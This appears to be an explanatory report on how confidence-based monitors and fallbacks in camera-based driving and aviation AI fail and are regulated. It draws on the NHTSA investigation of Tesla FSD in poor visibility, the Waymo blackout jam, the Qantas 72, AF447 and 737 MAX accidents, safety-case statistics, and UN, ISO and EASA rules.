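Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It then introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor for the system and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The count later rose to nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

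NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system monitoring camera visibility did not detect common conditions such as glare, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and its monitor therefore failed together, probably from a common cause, because a car with only cameras has little other data for checking their visibility.

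The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, but not that it would have prevented them. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of reading the camera sensors, "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the monitor update or which cars had it.

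NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the same day it closed the first stage. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, partly because it includes newer model years. In the opening document, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated monitor and added six recent incidents that may be related.

The 24 questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, cover much of what an outsider would need in order to judge a confidence-based fallback. Among other things, NHTSA wants to know:

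- how much time passes before the monitor recognises poor visibility, before it alerts the driver and before FSD switches off;
- which confidence value triggers each alert;
- how often two versions of the monitor missed real problems and how often they raised false alarms;
- what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and what the trade-offs were.

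NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, and whether it studied the effect on drivers. A driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a silent yellow message, even if the monitor detects the problem in time. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It also asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate, including one that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

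Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on confidence values, false alarms and the individual crashes. The case still seems to be open, with no recall so far. NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, which would be by September 2027. It then closes the case or presses for a recall. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the missed and late alerts, an official concern based on a small number of crashes, amount to a safety defect.

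### Needless braking

On the same day as the information request, NHTSA closed an investigation into the opposite error, unexpected braking. The investigation began in 2022 and covered 695,000 Teslas, and NHTSA closed it because it saw little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Needless braking can be dangerous on a freeway. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, describes a Tesla that was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged, before a fatal rear-end collision. A near-identical death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier. It is unclear why the cars stopped, and the two cases may not have involved a fallback, but a car that stopped needlessly in the same place would face the same danger.

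### Waymo's taxis in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis, which are Level 4 vehicles, are designed to treat a junction with unlit traffic lights as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days.

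On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than the remote staff could answer them. For example, if the staff could answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrived, 300 cars would be waiting after half an hour, many of them in a traffic lane, and the next car to send a request would wait seven and a half minutes.

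In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count also includes cars held up by other traffic, so not all of the stops were related to dark signals.

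The city's account, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), is less favourable. Combining the two gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to the remote staff rise far above normal | Waymo |
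| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation was already in firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, though it may have stopped for a reason other than dark signals.

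Each car's caution was reasonable on its own, but hundreds of cars met the same unusual scene at once and relied on the same remote staff. This was therefore a common-cause failure of the fallback rather than of perception. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent. An underconfidence attack that affected many cars at once would put the same strain on the remote staff.

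Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, which has much the same effect as lowering the confidence threshold for that situation. Most of the requests this prevents are probably needless, but a few may be justified. Waymo did not report in either account how often the staff told a car to wait.

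Waymo argued that the event did not call for new rules. The city disagreed and asked the CPUC to require emergency plans and make data on stopped cars public. Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the city's supervisors doubted the promised changes were enough. While reviewing a separate request from Waymo, CPUC staff asked for more information on rider safety during disruptions, which Waymo supplied in May, according to a CPUC letter (2026). After another traffic breakdown on 4 July, the mayor asked the state for tighter rules, KQED reported. So far, the follow-up seems to have produced hearings and extra paperwork but no new rule on remote confirmation.

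### Qantas Flight 72

Airliners have automatically checked their own sensor data for decades, and accident investigators have published details of several failures. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011). At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

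The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, after comparing each with the median of all three. The check worked in three steps:

1. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers ignored the new values and kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
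2. If the deviation lasted more than a second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
3. If it was shorter, they went back to the current average when the 1.2 seconds were over.

Unit 1 began to send brief false values of about 50 degrees, labelled as valid, when the true angle was about 2 degrees. Each spike was too short to get the unit rejected, and most did no harm. But the computers did not repeat the comparison at the moment they returned to the current average, so a second spike that arrived at that moment was accepted and raised the average to about 26 degrees. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

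Two of the three units were right throughout, so the aircraft had enough redundancy, but the rule for combining their outputs was flawed. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, which has the same kind of logic, the flaw had affected an aircraft's flight path only once. That low rate is reassuring about random faults but not about deliberate attacks. Airbus has since redesigned the rule. Rules that wait for several camera frames to agree also depend on timing, and tests with constant or single errors might not reveal a similar flaw in them.

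### Air France Flight 447

The monitor correctly detected a fault on Air France Flight 447, another A330, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. According to the final report (2012) by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the autopilot switched itself off because the measured speeds no longer agreed, and handed control to the two co-pilots while the captain was resting. The flight computers also went into a simpler mode without the usual protection against a stall.

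The aircraft was in level flight and still flyable, and the speed readings recovered within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the handover, and all 228 people on board died.

Unlike the drivers in the experiments on silent failures, these pilots got an alert immediately, but they still didn't understand what was happening. The BEA attributes this partly to surprise and partly to training, because neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The fault that switched off the autopilot had also taken away information the pilots needed to fly by hand. A driver would be in a similar position if glare or fog caused a handover and also made it hard for the driver to see.

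A second data check, which rejected unlikely readings, made matters worse by silencing a correct stall warning when the situation was most extreme. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped although the stall continued. The aircraft was moving forward so slowly that the computers treated its angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning could not sound without them. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

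### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a new automatic function called MCAS used only one per flight. If that sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) concluded in its final report (2019) that the plane's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high because it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair.

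The right-hand sensor was working, so comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error, but MCAS did not compare them. The cockpit was supposed to show a message when the sensors disagreed, but a software mistake made the message appear only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. The pilots could stop MCAS by adjusting the tail themselves, but it started again five seconds later, and they countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

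The crew was the remaining safeguard. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it, and the KNKT concluded that this assumption was wrong. The assumption had held on the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same faulty sensor, switched off the electric tail control and landed safely, but one such success is poor evidence that a handover works.

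A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This solution depends on the aircraft being safe to fly without MCAS, and a car that loses its only working perception system has no equally simple fallback.

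### Where the analogy with learned perception ends

In all three aircraft cases, the faulty signal was a single number with a known physical meaning. An angle of attack of 50 degrees in level cruise is clearly wrong, and other sensors measured the same quantity. A neural network that detects lane lines or pedestrians describes a whole scene, and a wrong description can be plausible. The car often has no independent measurement to check it against.

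Fixed rules handled the signals, so investigators could trace the Qantas failure to one condition in an algorithm, and Airbus could change that condition and check the result. A neural network has no single condition to correct, and retraining it can introduce new errors.

Aircraft data also usually come with a label of valid or invalid rather than a graded score, so these accidents provide no evidence about calibration. The Qantas unit that labelled false values as valid is probably the closest counterpart to a wrong output with high confidence. The accidents are relevant to the steps after the score, where the system has to decide whether to trust an input and a person may suddenly have to take over.

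### What incident records leave out

In the United States, manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. Lambert (2026) analysed these reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of them, or nearly 4,000 crashes. In virtually all of its reports, Tesla withholds the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the operational design domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

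Journalists have used the remaining details, such as the city, vehicle, speed and time, to match Tesla's reports to crashes in the local news. Hill and Parkinson reported three new matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026). Such a match can show that driver assistance was on, but not whether the monitor detected a problem or the driver got an alert.

Tesla's large share of the reports doesn't show that its system is more dangerous, because its drivers probably also cover the most miles with assistance, as Lambert acknowledges. Calculating a crash rate requires knowing the distance driven. Nine crashes would mean one every 1.1 million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust, but one every 111 million if it had driven a billion. The mileage that NHTSA requested won't provide the rate for these conditions, because it is broken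 down by month, driving mode and car model but not by visibility.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD, and NHTSA believes some may be missing. Crash reports also leave out every time the monitor worked and every missed alert that ended without a crash. Without those counts, nobody can calculate how often a monitor misses a problem.

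Waymo's figures have similar gaps. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, the company said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It kept the number of stops confidential until its filing three weeks later, and the city still doesn't know where each stop happened or how long it lasted. SFMTA believes that the city's own count also missed many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

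An attack would be hard to recognise in any of these records. After an overconfidence attack, the log would show a wrong output with a normal score, just as after an ordinary mistake. The manipulated object might be gone by the time anyone looked for it, or the manipulation might be mistaken for dirt or damage. To reproduce the error, investigators would need the original camera images, the confidence scores and the exact software version. For each crash in the Tesla case, NHTSA asks for video, vehicle logs and the software version, so its files might contain such evidence. But none of its 24 questions concerns deliberate manipulation, and Tesla can ask the agency to keep the answers confidential.

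The absence of known attacks in crash records is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Even very good records may not reveal a cause. The Qantas 72 investigators had the flight recorder and the faulty unit, and spent three years on the case. They worked out how the false values got past the check, but never found out why the unit produced them.

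## Safety cases and rules: what evidence a fallback needs

Crash records leave out most missed alerts, so a manufacturer cannot rely on them to show that a fallback works. It has to make that argument before the vehicle goes into service, usually in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues define as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. Engineers identify the hazards of the whole vehicle, derive safety requirements for each component, and show that the component meets them within the operational design domain, since the claims do not hold outside it. After approval, the vehicle has to log any event that would invalidate the safety case.

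A claim such as "the fallback is reliable" is too vague for any test to refute. A bounded claim for a motorway system might have three parts:

- When perception is wrong enough to cause a crash or a lane departure, the fallback starts early enough to prevent it.
- If the cause is accidental, the fallback fails to start in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such cases.
- Evaluators who knew the monitor and could change the scene, but not the car's electronics, spent six months trying to prevent the fallback and could not.

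The last part reports a search and not a rate, because nobody knows how often an attacker will try or with what.

### Building the case

The table lists the evidence for this claim and what would count against it.

| Evidence | What it should show | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration by operating condition | Scores match the share of correct outputs at night, in rain, in tunnels and so on | Scores far above that share in any one condition |
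| Tests by adaptive evaluators | People who know the monitor cannot stop the fallback from starting | One manipulation that repeatedly stops it |
| Injected confident errors | Other checks start the fallback when a wrong output has a high score | A crash or lane departure before any check reacts |
| Shared-cause analysis | No single cause defeats both perception and the monitor | One object, software update or power fault that defeats both |
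| Independently sensed check | A sensor that perception does not use reveals dangerous errors | A dangerous error that this sensor cannot measure |
| Limit on needless fallbacks | The system is cautious without constant false alarms | More needless stops or takeover requests than the limit allows |
| Tested end state | The car reaches a safe state if nobody responds | A car that drifts out of its lane while waiting, or stops where others are likely to hit it |

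Calibration needs to be measured separately for each condition because a good average can hide poor calibration in one of them. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.99 on 100,000 outputs. It is right on 99 percent of the 95,000 daytime outputs but on only 90 percent of the 5,000 from rainy nights. The overall calibration error is only 0.45 percentage points, but the error on rainy nights is 9 percentage points.

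Error injection tests what happens when the confidence score gives no warning. Testers replace the model's output with a wrong one, give it a high score, and see whether anything else stops the car. In the OpenPilot simulations, braking based on an independent distance sensor worked against false distances but mostly failed against false curvature. A safety case for that car would therefore need another check on lane position, or a narrower claim.

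Tests of the fallback's end state need to keep the perception error present. A car keeps steering while it waits for its driver to take over, and if a manipulated road surface caused the takeover request, the car may still be steering by that surface. A test that restores normal perception as soon as the alert sounds would miss this.

All seven results must also come from the same software version with the same thresholds. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass the tests for missed fallbacks with a strict threshold, meet the limit on needless fallbacks with a loose one, and sell a car that would fail one of the two requirements.

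### Thirty thousand trials without a miss

If a monitor misses a share $p$ of dangerous failures, it has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of missing none in $n$ independent trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true share is below $p$, a perfect result must have a probability of at most 5 percent at that share:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

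For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives about 30,000 trials with no misses. A test plan that allows one miss needs about 47,400 trials, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. The manufacturer has to choose the plan in advance. Even a monitor ten times better than required has a 26 percent chance of at least one miss in 30,000 trials, so the manufacturer will be tempted to fix the fault, repeat the failed trial and report a perfect score.

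Each trial requires perception to be dangerously wrong, because the monitor otherwise has nothing to catch. If that happens once every 10,000 kilometres, 30,000 trials require 300 million kilometres of driving. A test fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year would need three years, and an update to the perception model could make the results obsolete.

Needless fallbacks are much easier to measure than missed ones, because every ordinary kilometre provides evidence about them. If the same fleet drove 30,000 kilometres without a needless fallback, which would take less than three hours, it would show that they occur less than once every 10,000 kilometres. Manufacturers will therefore know far more about needless fallbacks than about missed ones, which makes it easy to tune a monitor in the wrong direction.

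The trials also have to be independent. If testers photograph 300 manipulated signs 100 times each, they have 30,000 images. But if a sign that fools the monitor in one photograph fools it in all of them, the evidence is closer to 300 trials, which supports a bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 100. The trials have to be representative too. If 1 percent of 30,000 independent trials take place on rainy nights, those 300 trials support a bound of only about 1 in 100 for such nights.

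*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying a bound on a model's failure rate and using it as the baseline for an onboard monitor. The monitor can start a minimum risk manoeuvre if conditions move outside those the certificate covers, as in extreme weather. The paper calculates sample sizes with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an observed average can be from the true one. Its example is a failure rate of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence.

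Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for such rare failures. Even with no failures observed, it requires about 2.3 billion billion trials, whereas the formula above requires 4.6 billion. At twenty frames a second, counting every frame as an independent trial, testing would take 3.6 billion years with Hoeffding's inequality and seven years with the formula above.

### Why the trials do not cover a chosen attack

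The 30,000 trials bound an average over the scenes that testers sampled, whereas an attacker can pick the worst scene. If $P(x)$ is the share of dangerous failures that occur in scene $x$, and $m(x)$ is the chance that the monitor misses one there, then

$$\text{tested: } \sum_x P(x)\,m(x) \qquad\qquad \text{attacked: } \max_x m(x)$$

Suppose the monitor always fails in one type of scene, which accounts for 1 in 100,000 dangerous failures. The average miss rate can still be well below 1 in 10,000, and the scene has a 74 percent chance of never coming up in 30,000 trials. Running 300,000 trials would probably reveal this scene, but not an object that somebody designs after the test.

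Robust conformal methods give a guarantee for every change to the input up to a set size, but stickers and patches exceed that size. For larger changes, the main evidence is that capable people tried to defeat the monitor and failed. The value of that evidence depends on what they knew, how long they had and whether they kept trying after a first failure, as Carlini and Wagner did.

Several teams are more likely than one to find a weakness. If each has a 50% chance of finding an existing weakness, three independent teams will all miss it one time in eight. Teams that use the same published methods are not independent, so the chance that they all miss it is higher.

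### Road rules

UN Regulation No. 157 contains the most detailed rules for a handover. Under its audit annex, the approval authority simulates a fault in at least one unit and checks the car's response. An inspector could simulate a wrong lane line with a high confidence score, but the regulation does not specify that test. For protection against attackers, it refers to UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity.

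Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must run an audited cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test whether its security measures work. The annex on threats includes manipulated sensor readings, such as those caused by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection of a vehicle's electrical and electronic components, and a sticker on a road sign does not touch any of them. A manufacturer has to test its countermeasures against such stickers if it lists them as a risk, but otherwise it may never do so.

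The voluntary standards leave a similar gap. ISO 21448 (2022) covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera performing poorly in glare, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. A manipulated sign exploits the kind of weakness that ISO 21448 covers, but an attacker causes it, so the safety and security teams could each leave it to the other. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends safety engineering to AI components in vehicles and includes guidance on arguing that they are safe. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle and leaves the manufacturer to justify its own pass criteria.

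The new UN rules on automated driving come in two nearly identical texts because countries belong to two different treaties. The first is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then begins its own process to adopt all or part of it, or gives notice of why it cannot.

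The second text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative told the UN forum in a report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under 10 June 2026, requires the safety case to describe how the system responds to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy and diversity of systems. This comes close to the shared-cause analysis in the table above, but a description is weaker evidence than a test. Another amendment requires manufacturers to document the limits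 of their simulation tools.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it require a test of the monitor under manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Only if the manufacturer's own risk assessment leads to one |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Established; needs national rules to take effect | Apparently not |
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until January 2027 | Apparently not |
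| ISO 21448 | Published, voluntary | No, attacks are outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | No fixed test |
| UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | No fixed test |

An approval authority could still request such a test. The global regulation lets each country decide whether to run its own confirmatory tests, and one of these could use a manipulated sign on a test track. Officials are still working on guidance on what evidence the rules require. The UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

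A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity addresses the problem more directly, since its scope, as given in iTeh's *prEN 18282*, includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err. But the standard covers high-risk AI in general, and the measures apply "where appropriate", so it seems unlikely to specify how a car's monitor should perform.

### Aviation rules

For decades, aviation authorities have approved software by tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and millions of learned numbers, and nobody can point to the part that fulfils the requirement to find the runway. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem to the loss of determinism (the same input always producing the same output), but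 a trained network with fixed weights is normally deterministic.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on this in a series of concept papers since 2021. The current one, Issue 2 of March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. Although the concept papers are not rules, EASA already applies them to individual certification projects through special conditions. A proposed Issue 3 would extend the guidance to operations with no human present, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026.

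EASA's rules are still at the proposal stage. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and a second will connect it to existing aviation law. The first proposal responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that contains the Act's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity. Those requirements call for measures against adversarial examples, which makes this the most direct legal route in either industry to a test under manipulation. However, they do not set a test or a pass mark.

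NPA 2025-07 also limits what AI may do. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it will at first cap how critical an AI system's function can be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The ban on learning helps the safety case because test results stay valid until the next controlled update. The cap reduces the evidence needed. If a less critical function can tolerate a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, 3,000 trials without a miss are enough, compared with 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

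In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions for applicants. Two apply well to confidence-based handover: whether validation covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents support this.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses and building on industry standards. It is a plan, so it does not require any tests.

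The main industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is not ready. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together. In August 2025 they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on the information security of aviation AI has the same target date. An applicant who wanted to certify a camera-based landing system today would have to agree on the evidence with the authority case by case.

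### How much evidence is practicable

Regulators concede that they lack good measures. NHTSA has written that the data, methods and metrics for automated driving performance standards do not exist yet. Under the new UN rules, manufacturers therefore argue their own case, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules contain no single pass mark. EASA asks for more evidence for functions that carry more risk.

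The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, supported the global regulation but objected to much of the draft. The draft required manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without defining how many scenarios are sufficient, which the Alliance said would create an "infinite test space". It also objected to the rule that an automated car "shall not cause collisions", because no driving system can meet an absolute standard.

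The second objection is correct, because showing that a rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials, so no finite number of trials can show a rate of zero. The first is partly correct, because no sample covers every manipulation. But the Alliance's preferred standard, the absence of unreasonable risk, contains no number either. And a search by adaptive evaluators is finite if the regulator fixes their access and time in advance.

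The Alliance argues that no government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages. It would prefer document audits, with enforcement once cars are on the road. That may work for faults that leave clear traces, but it is a weak safeguard against silent failures, which may leave none.

Simulation is the most affordable source of large numbers of trials. If a run with an injected error takes one minute, 100 computers can complete 30,000 runs in five hours and repeat them after every update. The results are only useful if the simulated car behaves like the real one. The Alliance considers the UN requirements on simulation too prescriptive, especially the provision on documenting the qualifications of individual staff. That provision does seem excessive, but a manufacturer should expect close questions about its simulator if it replaces 300 million kilometres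 of driving with five hours of computing.

Other critics think regulators require too little evidence. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decision-making people cannot follow are unsuitable for aircraft, and that AI should meet the same standards as any other equipment. It also warned that an AI system may invent an answer at the edge of its operational domain without alerting the user, which would be a silent failure. Applied strictly, the association's position would rule out today's neural networks for camera-based landing, however well they performed in tests.

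*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that neither ED-324 nor NPA 2025-07 contains a criterion for whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. This matters for a fallback because its safety case can satisfy every listed requirement and still omit the failure that causes an accident. However, a completeness check can only compare the safety case with hazards that somebody has thought of. To cover other manipulations, the case has to rely on checks that work without recognising the attack, such as a separate sensor that detects a solid object ahead.
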